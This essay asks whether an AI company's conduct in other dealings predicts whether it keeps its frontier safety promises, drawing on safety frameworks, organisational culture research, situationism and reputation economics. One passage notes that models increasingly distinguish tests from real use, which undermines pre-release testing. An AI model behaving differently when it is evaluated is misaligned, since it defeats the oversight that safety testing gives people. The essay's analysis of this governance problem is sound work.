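# Does a company's conduct in other dealings predict whether it will keep its AI safety promises?

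## What is being predicted, and from what

The companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, report what they find, guard the models against theft and, in some cases, hold a model back. Most of these promises are voluntary, and outsiders can check few of them directly. So officials, customers, investors and journalists often judge how far to trust a company on safety by how it behaves in the rest of its business.

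Suppose a company has promised to withhold any model that fails its safety tests. A rival is about to release a comparable model, and the company will lose customers each week it delays. A government official has to decide whether to rely on the promise without seeing the test results. She does know whether the company pays its partners on time and lets departing employees speak freely. How much, if at all, should that change her estimate of how likely the company is to hold the model back?

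Whether a company has kept a promise depends partly on the promise's wording. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model of "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". But one clause covers almost exactly the official's situation. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism at the time. A release under the clause might not break any promise, so the official would be predicting how OpenAI will use its own exception.

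### Kinds of safety promise

A safety promise is a public statement by an AI company that it will do something, or refrain from something, in order to limit serious harm from its models. Most fall under one of five heads:

- Testing. Google promises new evaluations whenever an update to a model brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The wording comes from Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), written for The Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies.
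- Security. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the maker of the Claude models promises to "maintain or improve on" what it calls ASL-3 protections, a package of automated filters, access limits, bug bounties and security controls.
- Reporting. Anthropic also promises Risk Reports, which set out how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risk. It publishes them online with some redactions.
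- Withholding a model. OpenAI's undertaking about High-capability models is the standard example.
- Funding research. Anthropic plans to pay for and complete "moonshot R&D for security", meaning unconventional projects to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers.

Companies also publish intentions that fall short of a promise. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public but "not hard commitments". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document the safety of a large training run before continuing it, but says only that OpenAI is "working on a framework" to codify this.

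These promises differ a lot in how much a company gives up to keep them. A risk report takes staff time and may cause some embarrassment. Holding back a finished model can mean losing revenue and falling behind competitors. Below, "pressure" means any situation in which a company loses money, time, market position or political favour by keeping a promise. Promises to withhold a model face the most pressure.

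### Frontier safety frameworks

Many of these promises come from frontier safety frameworks. A framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

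The usual logic is "if-then". If a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the company will delay if it is not. In OpenAI's version, roughly, the company picks a few areas of severe harm, such as cyberattacks, and sets two thresholds in each. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open new ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. A committee of OpenAI's own safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

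The law now covers some AI safety promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. But this framework can be separate from the policy a company is known for, so a company could break its best-known promise without owing a fine. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules. Anthropic published a similar document in December 2025, which Gallagher complains is much thinner than the company's voluntary policy.

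### Kept, broken, revised, or too vague to break

A company keeps a promise if it does what the promise required while the promise was in force, and breaches it if it does not. Changing or withdrawing a promise before it falls due is a revision, not a breach.

Anthropic provides a small example of both a breach and a revision. In its public log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, which was a breach, though apparently a trivial one. It then revised the policy by lengthening the interval to six months, so tests in the fifth month would be on time.

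Revisions can be far larger than that. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if rivals did not. Anthropic made this revision openly, announcing the new version and publishing its reasons.

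Other companies have weakened their wording more quietly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote in its draft framework of February 2025 that it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. By August it had changed this to "we may notify". Google DeepMind had tied one of its danger thresholds to a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but in the next version it replaced the doubling with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found these edits by comparing the versions, and found no change log or clear justification for them. They acknowledge that the companies' internal practice may have stayed the same.

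Whether a company drops a promise openly matters a great deal for judging its honesty, but less to someone who was relying on the promise and has lost it either way. A useful forecast therefore has to cover both whether the promise will still be in force when it is needed and whether the company will then keep it.

Some promises are too vague for anyone to break. When OpenAI writes, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it continues to "invest aggressively in alignment research", it names no sum and no date, and almost any budget would fit. More awkwardly, the withholding promise has some of the same trouble. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), objected that OpenAI never stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so that the document "isn't much of a commitment". Compare xAI's rule that it will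 not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. Gallagher could check that one, and accuses xAI of ignoring it within a week. (xAI replied that the rule did not cover a coding model, so even a number leaves room for argument.)

### How vague are the promises?

The fullest attempt to answer this is a study by Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will".

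Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores. The promise that concerns the official in the example is a clear policy to halt development when safeguards fall short. No company scored above 50% on it, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The authors conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

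Frameworks lose marks for every subject they leave out, so the median of 18% is not the share of promises that outsiders can check. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational. The authors disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company that came third, to write its framework. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which predates the 2026 rewrite. They graded documents rather than behaviour, so a company with detailed promises and poor follow-through would score well.

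Counting breaches can mislead, because a company that promises little, in vague language, will have a clean record. Critics can more easily show a breach when a company has written down deadlines and numbers.

### Conduct elsewhere

The evidence on the other side of the inference is how a company treats people and rules in matters other than its safety promises. For an AI company that mainly includes:

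- employees: pay, exit contracts, and what happens to people who complain
- business partners and suppliers: whether it honours agreements once they become inconvenient
- customers and the public: privacy, pricing, and honesty about what its products can do
- investors: the accuracy of the figures and forecasts it gives them
- its own board: whether executives tell directors what they need to know
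- the law: copyright, competition, tax and the rest, along with how it lobbies over new rules

Safety promises and a company's other dealings can overlap. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised to protect staff who report violations, and not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could stop people from raising safety concerns. These are safety promises, but they also concern how the company treats its employees. Unlike paying suppliers on time, this treatment affects whether outsiders would hear of a breach.

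### Meaning it, being able to do it, and holding to it

People who ask whether they can trust a company on safety tend to run three questions together.

One is sincerity, or whether the people in charge meant the promise when they made it. Outsiders can't observe this, but they can look for signs that the company is preparing to keep it. A company that sets a budget and assigns someone to the work before the promise falls due has at least acted as if it meant it.

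Keeping a promise also depends on ability, which a sincere company may lack. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a company might run every test it promised and still miss the danger. Authority can be missing too. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, the assessors could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of its executives.

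Steadiness is whether the company will still keep the promise under pressure. A company under pressure rarely has to break the promise openly, because it can decide that its model falls just short of the threshold, in which case the promise does not apply. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

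The answers can differ, and conduct in other dealings is better evidence for some than for others. Fair dealing with partners might be a sign of sincerity, but it is hardly evidence that a company's engineers can catch a model that behaves well only while they are testing it.

### Three views of the inference

On the character view, honesty is a lasting trait of a company because the same leaders and habits shape its different dealings. A company that misleads its investors or treats its staff unfairly would therefore be more likely to break a safety promise.

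On the incentive view, companies respond to gains and penalties, so conduct in one area predicts conduct in another only where the incentives are similar. A company's good treatment of partners who can sue is therefore poor evidence about whether it will keep an AI safety promise that nobody can enforce.

On the structure view, trustworthiness is specific to a task and depends on who makes the decision and what checks they face. The official should ask who can stop the release, and who would find out if they didn't stop it, before she asks how the company treats its suppliers.

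### Why the direct evidence is scarce

How a company has kept its safety promises so far, where there is a record, is surely better evidence than its conduct in other dealings. But there is very little such evidence for the promises that matter most.

The conditions that trigger a company's most demanding safety promises rarely occur. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, and its Critical thresholds date largely from then. More than two and a half years later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the first model to reach one, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until safeguards were ready, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, it announced that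 it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before anyone could learn whether the company would keep it. The pledge stood from September 2023 to February 2026. In its current policy, Anthropic writes that the situation it had come to fear, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

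Outsiders can't see much of the rest. Companies run the decisive tests themselves, on models that the public may not know exist. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools, which outsiders had no obvious way to discover. A company also leaves no public trace when it quietly shelves a model for safety reasons or quietly skips a test.

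## The view that a company's honesty is a lasting trait

The official in the example knows how the company treats its partners and its departing staff. On the character view, this tells her something real about whether it will hold back a dangerous model. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A company has stable ways of making decisions.
2. It decides in the same way across different areas, because the same people, habits and excuses are at work in each.
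3. Small dealings reveal those ways of deciding.
4. So they will show when a safety promise becomes costly.

The conclusion in the last line depends on the further assumption that habits people formed when little was at stake will last when a great deal is.

### Stable ways of deciding

Founders have an outsized influence on a company's habits. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985), argued that founders pass on their assumptions mainly through what they pay attention to, whom they hire and promote, and how they react in a crisis. Staff copy the behaviour that earns rewards. If it works, they stop seeing it as a choice and teach it to newcomers as the way things are done.

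Leaders also tend to promote people who think as they do, and employees who dislike how the company behaves are more likely to leave. A company can therefore keep its habits even after replacing most of its staff.

*The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), by the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand, is the best-known account of how this works for misconduct. It describes three processes that reinforce one another: a corrupt act becomes part of the routine (institutionalisation), people find excuses for it (rationalisation), and newcomers learn to accept it (socialisation).

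Anand gives an example in the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*. An official at a large American pharmacy chain knew that Medicare, the public health insurer, wrongly refused about 10% of claims. The official had staff duplicate every tenth claim instead of contesting the refusals. The excuse was that the pharmacy took no more than Medicare owed it. The practice continued after the official left, and the clerk who typed in the duplicates didn't know why she was doing it.

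Newcomers to a corrupt group usually join in by small steps, each only slightly worse than the last. Veterans praise them as "aggressive" or "loyal" and encourage them to blame their misgivings on naivety. Those who keep doubting face ostracism until they quit. Corrupt groups may also look for recruits who already seem receptive, such as friends and relatives.

These mechanisms can change a company as well as preserve it, which is a problem for the character view. If objectors leave, a good culture can go bad fairly quickly. Recovery is harder because the people who might have led it have gone, and Aizawa (2019), in *Why Corruptions Become Normalized*, stresses how difficult normalised corruption is to stop. Bad conduct last year should therefore predict this year's conduct better than good conduct does. AI companies also change unusually fast. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, added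 a for-profit arm in 2019 and announced plans for another restructuring in 2024.

### The same habits in different areas

In most AI companies, a few executives make the major decisions about contracts, investors and model releases, and they can justify different decisions with the same excuse. Someone used to thinking "if we hold back, a less careful rival will win" can apply it to a harsh employment contract and then to a shortened safety test. Trahan (2011), in *Culture-Based Theories and Organizational Crime*, uses learning theory to argue that such excuses spread from the top down through entire organisations.

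Some evidence suggests that ethical and safety failures have common roots. Hald (2020), in *Causal and corrective organisational culture*, analysed 74 case-study articles on institutional failures, including accidents and corruption, and found 23 recurring cultural factors, which safety and ethical failures largely shared. One of these, managers ignoring warnings, came up more often before disasters that killed people. But all these organisations had failed. Many others presumably have managers who ignore warnings and never end up in a case study, so the official can't use this result to judge how worried to be when she sees such a manager.

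The main objection comes from Ashforth and Anand themselves, who argue that people develop separate identities for separate roles and groups. In a passage reproduced by the online library organism.earth, they write that an "otherwise ethically-minded individual" may set aside general norms to favour the group at outsiders' expense. This explains how decent people come to do wrong at work, but it also means that their decency in one setting is weak evidence of how they will behave in another.

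A company can build trust among its staff while deceiving outsiders. *Trusted to Deceive* (Jenkins and Delbridge, 2017) describes VoiceTel, a pseudonym for a British company that answered telephones for other businesses. Managers built a family-like culture of trust inside the company, but its receptionists pretended to callers that they were sitting in the client's office, and took pride in lying well. An outsider who judged VoiceTel by its treatment of staff would have wrongly expected it to be candid with callers. The deception was legal and fairly harmless, and this is only one company, so the case shows that such a split is possible, not that it is common.

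Large companies also contain many groups. Shover and Hochstetler (2002), in *Cultural explanation and organizational crime*, criticised researchers for assuming that a company has one uniform culture and for neglecting the effects of hierarchy. Ross and Arnold (2026), in *Rethinking Organizational Ethical Culture*, still find the concept of ethical culture unclear, including whether it describes individuals, teams or whole organisations. The lawyer who drafts exit contracts and the researcher who tests a model for biological risks may have little in common beyond their employer. This objection is weaker when the same few executives decide on both the contracts and the testing.

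It also matters whom the misconduct is meant to benefit. *The Role of Employee Honesty and Loyalty* (2026) proposes a model of how misconduct on the company's behalf becomes institutional, and emphasises that the ambiguity of such misconduct shapes how colleagues respond. A loyal employee might report a theft from the company at once but hesitate to report a skipped test that helped it beat a rival. If so, the official should give more weight to wrongs done for the company than to those done against it.

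### What small dealings reveal

Companies write their safety policies carefully because they know outsiders will read them. They may be less guarded with a supplier or an employee who has resigned. Schein distinguished between what a visitor can observe in an organisation, the values it professes and the assumptions its members take for granted, and he thought the assumptions drove behaviour. A frontier safety framework is a statement of professed values. Ordinary dealings might reveal more about the assumptions, and they also provide far more evidence, since a company pays invoices and loses staff every week but may decide whether to withhold a finished model only once in several years.

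However, Schein also warned that visible practices are hard for outsiders to interpret. A harsh exit contract might mean that the leaders want to silence critics, or that a lawyer reused a standard template and no senior person read it. Such carelessness could endanger safety promises too, but the official would want a different remedy for it than for bad faith. She might learn more from what the leaders do once someone points out the harsh terms to them.

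She also sees an unrepresentative sample of companies' conduct, because former employees leak the contracts that anger them and journalists investigate famous companies most. An obscure developer might look better only because nobody has investigated it.

### When the promise becomes costly

Suppose a company's decision-makers would dislike breaking their word, even if doing so brought no fine or bad publicity. If nobody can enforce a promise, they will keep it only when that dislike outweighs what they would gain by breaking it.

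This gives the character view its best argument for the final step. A company that breaks its word to save $10,000 shows that its integrity cost is below $10,000, which will hardly restrain it when $1 billion is at stake. But a company that gives up $10,000 to keep its word shows only that its integrity cost is above $10,000. Petty dishonesty is therefore fairly strong evidence that a company will break a safety promise, while petty honesty is only weak evidence that it will keep one.

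The weak point of this view is that it assumes people are equally reluctant to break every promise. An executive might be happy to squeeze a supplier but horrified at releasing a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. Another might find it harder to mistreat a supplier they speak to on the phone than to release the model, because its harm may seem remote.

Survey research doesn't settle the matter. Employees who describe their organisation's ethical or safety culture as poor generally report more misconduct, but the misconduct is often minor, or the questions combine minor and serious acts. A 37-item scale that the management scholar Muel Kaptein used in 2011 ranges from "doing business with disreputable suppliers" to "violating international labor or human rights". Other surveys ask what employees intend to do, such as whether they would call an ethics hotline, rather than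 what they have done. The surveys also rely heavily on self-reports, which are least reliable for illegal or very harmful acts.

It is therefore unclear whether companies with worse cultures are more likely to commit serious, deliberate wrongs, such as knowingly releasing a dangerous model in breach of a public promise. Shover and Hochstetler complained in 2002 that cultural explanations were popular despite having no demonstrated predictive value, and that much of the support for them came from interpreting events afterwards. Their complaint is still fair for the most serious kinds of misconduct.

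### Can a company have a character at all?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can hold views of its own, which nobody can work out by counting its members' opinions one question at a time. They reject the general form of the claim that only people are honest or dishonest, and that "this company is dishonest" is shorthand for a remark about its managers.

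To adapt their reasoning, imagine three directors whose policy is to hold a model back if it is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Hold it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views contradict the policy. If the board votes on the two reasons and then applies its policy, it will hold the model back, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. If it votes directly on the release, it will release the model. The same directors, with the same beliefs, can therefore make the company behave differently depending on the procedure they use.

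So a company can be an agent in a sense that goes beyond its individual managers. This only partly supports the character view, because the company's consistency here comes from a voting rule. Someone who holds the structure view would say the official should ask about that rule.

Another philosopher, Miranda Fricker, comes closer to supporting the character view. She argues (2020) that institutional vice lies in an organisation's ethos, roughly the values and motives that its members collectively sustain, and in culpable failures to put that ethos into practice. One of her examples is "inferential inertia", in which an institution has the information it needs but doesn't draw the conclusion. An AI company that filed away worrying test results and did nothing about them would have this vice, even if every employee was conscientious in private.

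List, Pettit and Fricker show that a company could have a character. Whether any particular company has one broad enough to govern its honesty in both invoices and safety tests is an empirical question, and philosophers such as John Doris doubt that even individual people have traits that general. If the character is really the chief executive's, the official should discard her estimate when he leaves, but a company ethos might outlast him.

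### The case against OpenAI

Critics of AI companies often reason as the character view recommends. The most ambitious example is *The OpenAI Files* (2025), compiled by two non-profit watchdogs, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project. It raises concerns about OpenAI's restructuring, the integrity of its chief executive Sam Altman, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. In the press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the Tech Oversight Project's director accused Altman of repeatedly lying to board members and of self-dealing. These are a campaigner's allegations. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on the report, according to Nolan's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025).

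The Files explicitly infer the company's character from Altman's, arguing that he "seems to embody the same contradictions that define the organization itself". The evidence includes remarks by senior colleagues such as Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who reportedly said that she did not feel comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Other critics have reasoned similarly. When twelve former employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, one of them called Altman a "person of low integrity" (Goldman, 2025). Tech Brew also relays a New Yorker allegation that colleagues at Altman's earlier companies repeatedly tried to push him out. If true, this would support the claim that the trait is lasting.

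The more than 200 sources counted in the press release are not all independent. Murati's remark and a similar one by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, both prominent on the report's home page, come from the same Atlantic article. Nolan notes that much of the material had already appeared in the press. Some of the critics she quotes went on to work for a rival. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike joined it. Their criticisms may still be right, and the two watchdogs say that they took no money from OpenAI's competitors. But the report collects concerns and doesn't record the promises OpenAI kept, so readers can't use it to work out how often OpenAI keeps its word.

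Much of *The OpenAI Files* emphasizes incentives rather than character. It describes promises that "crumbled under the weight of market forces" and says that the founders' good intentions are not the question. It attributes the restructuring to investors who made their funding conditional on changes, including the removal of a cap on their profits. Its proposed reforms include vetting leaders for integrity, which makes sense if character is the problem, and stronger governance, which makes sense either way.

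### The case against Anthropic

In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, published a long post arguing that Anthropic is untrustworthy. He addressed it mainly to the company's own staff. His opening example is an assurance that Anthropic's leaders allegedly gave in private to investors and prospective employees, that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. At least two early investors came away believing this. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as pushing the boundaries of AI capabilities. (Some Anthropic employees have reportedly said that the assurance was never an explicit commitment.)

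Samin then asks employees whether the leaders would keep their promises to them if doing so meant falling behind in the race. Here he comes close to stating the inference from a company's past dealings to whether it will keep a promise that would put it at a disadvantage. He also asks employees to compare how likely the whole list of incidents would be if Anthropic were truthful about itself and if the leaders mostly wanted to win.

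His best argument is that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, their changes of mind should go both ways, whereas in his account they consistently go towards less caution. This is evidence against the idea that they were simply learning, but it is weaker evidence of dishonesty. Competition would also push a sincere company towards less caution, and a company whose first policy was too ambitious would mostly loosen it as it gained experience. A proper test would also need a full list of changes, including those that made the policy stricter.

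Samin also explains good and bad behaviour inconsistently, attributing the good to incentives and the bad to the leaders' character. He grants that other leading AI companies behaved worse than Anthropic over a Californian safety bill, but says that Anthropic's better conduct is "fully explained by having to maintain a good image internally". If pressure from staff can explain that, pressure from investors can explain the bad behaviour, and Samin himself blames Amazon's interests for some of the lobbying. Several of his new allegations also rest on unnamed sources, so readers can't check them.

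Both texts mix conduct elsewhere with the record on safety promises:

| Kind of evidence | *The OpenAI Files* | Samin on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct elsewhere | Plans to lift the cap on investors' profits; colleagues' complaints about Altman; conflicts of interest | Lobbying to weaken AI bills; seeking investment from the UAE and Qatar |
| Safety promises | Alleged failures to keep past safety commitments | Commitments dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy, some allegedly without notice |
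| Some of each | Exit contracts that barred criticism | Exit contracts that barred criticism; private assurances about the frontier |

Much of the persuasive force comes from the middle row, which doesn't depend on the character view. A company that has dropped several safety promises is more likely to drop another, whether the reason is its character, its incentives or its structure. The character view adds the claim that the top row should worry the official even if the middle row were empty, but neither text argues for that separately.

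The profit cap is probably the most relevant item in the top row. It was a public promise about OpenAI's mission, and OpenAI moved to withdraw it when investors objected. That is much more like withdrawing a safety promise under pressure than paying a supplier late is.

Later events have tested Samin's reasoning a little. Three months after his post, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, much as a reader of the post would have expected. But Samin had also asked whether the leaders would "direct your attention to the promises they drop", clearly expecting that they would not, and this time they did. OpenAI's handling of Astra is harder to judge. A reader of the Files might not have predicted the slowdown, but would have been less surprised by the plan to rewrite the framework soon afterwards.

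## The view that conduct follows incentives

On the incentive view, even a cynical company would pay partners who can sue it, so the official in the example learns little from seeing the company pay them. She should instead ask what the company would gain by releasing the model and what it would lose afterwards.

Research in psychology and economics supports this view. Psychologists have found that honesty in one situation is a poor guide to honesty in another. Economists have worked out when a purely self-interested company would keep its word, and found that it would do so fairly often.

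### Honesty in different situations

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. Many children who cheated in one setting were honest in another. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) argued more broadly that personality traits are poor predictors of what someone will do in a particular situation. This approach, called situationism, became prominent in psychology in the late 1960s and 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*.

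In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, Doris (1998) used this research to argue against the traditional idea of character. He argued that differences in behaviour often owe more to circumstances than to personality, and that few people have a trait such as honesty that holds across very different situations. He also held that good and bad dispositions coexist in the same person. One of his examples is Wirths, a doctor who secretly treated Jewish patients after the Nazis had made it illegal and later became a war criminal at Auschwitz.

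Doris proposes "local" traits instead of broad ones. A local trait is stable over time but tied to a narrow kind of situation. A company might, for example, be scrupulously honest about invoices. The official could then trust its invoices, but she couldn't infer anything from that about its honesty on safety tests.

Doris opens his paper with a weak experiment, in which Alice Isen and Paula Levin had someone drop a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Of the 16 callers who had just found a dime in the coin slot, 14 helped pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing. The sample was small, and other psychologists who repeated the experiment in the 1970s did not find the effect.

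Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are more relevant, because they concern pressure. An experimenter told volunteers to give a protesting stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. When Milgram asked other people how far they would go, they predicted stopping at about 150 volts on average, and nobody expected to go beyond 300. In one standard version of the experiment, 65% of the volunteers went to the maximum of 450. A chief executive who says he would hold back a dangerous model is making the same kind of forecast about himself, and he may be wrong even if he is entirely sincere.

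But these situations are not incentives in an economist's sense. The people who found a dime weren't being paid to help a stranger, and Milgram's volunteers earned nothing extra by continuing. In another study that Doris discusses, people in a hurry failed to help a man, and some apparently never noticed that he needed help. A launch deadline could have the same effect on staff who are reading test results. Situationism therefore weakens the character view more than it supports the incentive view. If the official takes it seriously, she should worry about haste and deference as well as money.

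### The reply from averages

Personality psychologists such as Seymour Epstein reply that behaviour on any single occasion is partly random, and that people look much more consistent when researchers average over many occasions.

Some arithmetic shows why both sides have a point. Suppose people's honesty on one occasion correlates at 0.2 with their honesty on any other, roughly the level psychologists usually report for tests like Hartshorne and May's. Their average honesty over 20 occasions will then correlate at 0.83 with their average over another 20, but at only 0.41 with their honesty on one further occasion. Observing more occasions could not raise the second figure above 0.45.

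The official has to predict what a company will do on one occasion. Doris notes that Epstein himself called predicting particular behaviour in particular situations "usually hopeless". A correlation of 0.41 could still help a regulator choose which of ten companies to inspect first, since she would be right more often than if she chose at random, but it is a poor basis for relying on one company's promise.

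Even 0.41 is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that the new occasion resembles the old ones. Doris argues that good behaviour shows virtue only if some of the situations put real pressure on the person to behave badly. A company that paid a thousand invoices on time while it had plenty of cash has shown only how it behaves without such pressure.

### Promises that no court enforces

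The standard economic account of why companies keep such promises is Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They assume that courts enforce nothing and that managers "place no value on honesty per se". Buyers can't judge a product's quality until they have bought it, so a company can make a quick profit by selling shoddy goods at the price of good ones, but all its customers then find out and leave.

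Klein and Leffler show that the threat of losing every customer is not enough to keep a company honest. In a perfectly competitive market, the price only just covers costs, so the company has no future profits to protect and will cheat. It stays honest only if customers pay a premium large enough that the future profits it would lose by cheating exceed the one-time gain. On this account, a company tends to keep its word when it has healthy profits that depend on its reputation, but not when it expects to lose its customers anyway.

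Klein and Leffler's model is less reassuring about safety promises than about product quality, because it relies on cheated buyers to punish the company. The people harmed by a dangerous AI model may never have bought anything from the company that released it. Its customers might even be pleased to get a powerful AI model that it had promised to withhold.

Pollution offers a rough comparison, since it too mostly harms outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies which broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as their legal penalties, with little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed this and found the same in more recent data. These are averages, and the market might react very differently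 to a breach that led to a catastrophe. Business customers might also take a reckless release as a sign that the company's products are unreliable. But for ordinary breaches that mainly endanger strangers, the official shouldn't count on reputational damage as a substitute for legal penalties.

A company's temptation to break its word also changes from month to month. Cabral (2002), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, describes a borrower who can either repay each loan or run off with the money. Suppose repaying leaves the borrower with a profit of 20% on each loan. He will keep repaying if he values next period's profit at least 80% as much as this period's. If the profit instead varies between 10% and 30% but still averages 20%, the threshold rises to about 82%, because the borrower has more reason to run off in a lean period, and a lender needs him to repay in those periods too.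 Similarly, a promise to withhold a model matters most when a rival is about to release one, so whether the company keeps it depends on its incentive at that time rather than its average incentive.

A company may also behave well to build a reputation. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that if others are even slightly unsure about a player's motives, the player may have reason to build a reputation early in a game, for instance for being "benevolent". A cynical young company might therefore treat its first partners generously, then lose its reason to do so as it comes to have less future business to protect.

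### Linking one promise to another

The incentive view can explain why some companies behave consistently across different areas without supposing that they have a character. The economist David Kreps proposed such an explanation in a 1990 chapter on corporate culture. *A Retrospective* (Itoh, 2016) summarises his theory. An employer and an employee can't write a contract that covers everything that might happen, so the employee has to trust the employer to be fair when something unforeseen comes up. The company's culture supplies simple principles for such cases, so that both sides can tell whether the employer has acted fairly. Each generation of managers protects the company's reputation because they benefit from it.

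If outsiders take one broken promise as a sign that a company doesn't keep its word in general, breaking a promise in one area will hurt its dealings in others. This discourages the company from breaking promises only if outsiders can agree on whether it has broken one, which they often can't with the vaguer safety promises.

Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied this kind of link between companies that compete in several markets and would like to keep prices high in all of them. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives a numerical example:

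- In the first market, two companies can sustain high prices if they value next period's profit at 0.5 or more of this period's.
- In the second, where the future counts for less, the threshold is 0.707.
- If undercutting in either market ends cooperation in both, a value of 0.618 is enough to sustain high prices in both.

The link works because the threat in the first market is stronger than it has to be, and the companies can use the excess in the second. Linking two identical markets achieves nothing, because neither has an excess that the other lacks. Thomas also finds that a link may not help when companies can see everything in one market but not in the other. The official's case is close to this, since a partner notices a late payment at once but may never hear about a skipped safety test.

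Even when links exist, they can be weak. In *Estimating the Strategic Effect of Multi-Market Contact*, Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2020) examined two companies that lead the Israeli markets for both packaged hummus and instant coffee, and estimated that linking the two markets could raise prices and profits by less than one percentage point. Most earlier studies, in industries such as airlines and banking, however, found that contact across markets weakened competition.

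Whether a company's treatment of its partners predicts its conduct on safety depends partly on the partners. If they would leave over a broken safety promise, the company has a reason to keep its promises. An official would learn more by asking partners what they would do if the company broke one than by asking whether it pays them on time.

### A simple model

A small model brings these points together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A company keeps a promise when

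g ≤ R + c

where g is what it would gain by breaking the promise, R is the penalty it expects and c is its integrity cost, the loss that its decision-makers feel from breaking their word. The expected penalty is

R = p × L × d/(1 − d)

p is the chance that someone discovers the breach, L is what the company then loses in each later period, and d is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. The last term adds up the weights on all future periods, d + d² + d³ and so on, which comes to 9 if d is 0.9.

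*A theory of social capital and trust* (Dupont and Karpoff, 2025) presents a more elaborate version of this model. In it, a seller keeps a promise if the gain from cheating is no more than the expected legal, market and social losses. The social losses include both guilt and the disapproval of peers. The simpler model here counts disapproval as a penalty in R, so c covers only the decision-makers' own reluctance.

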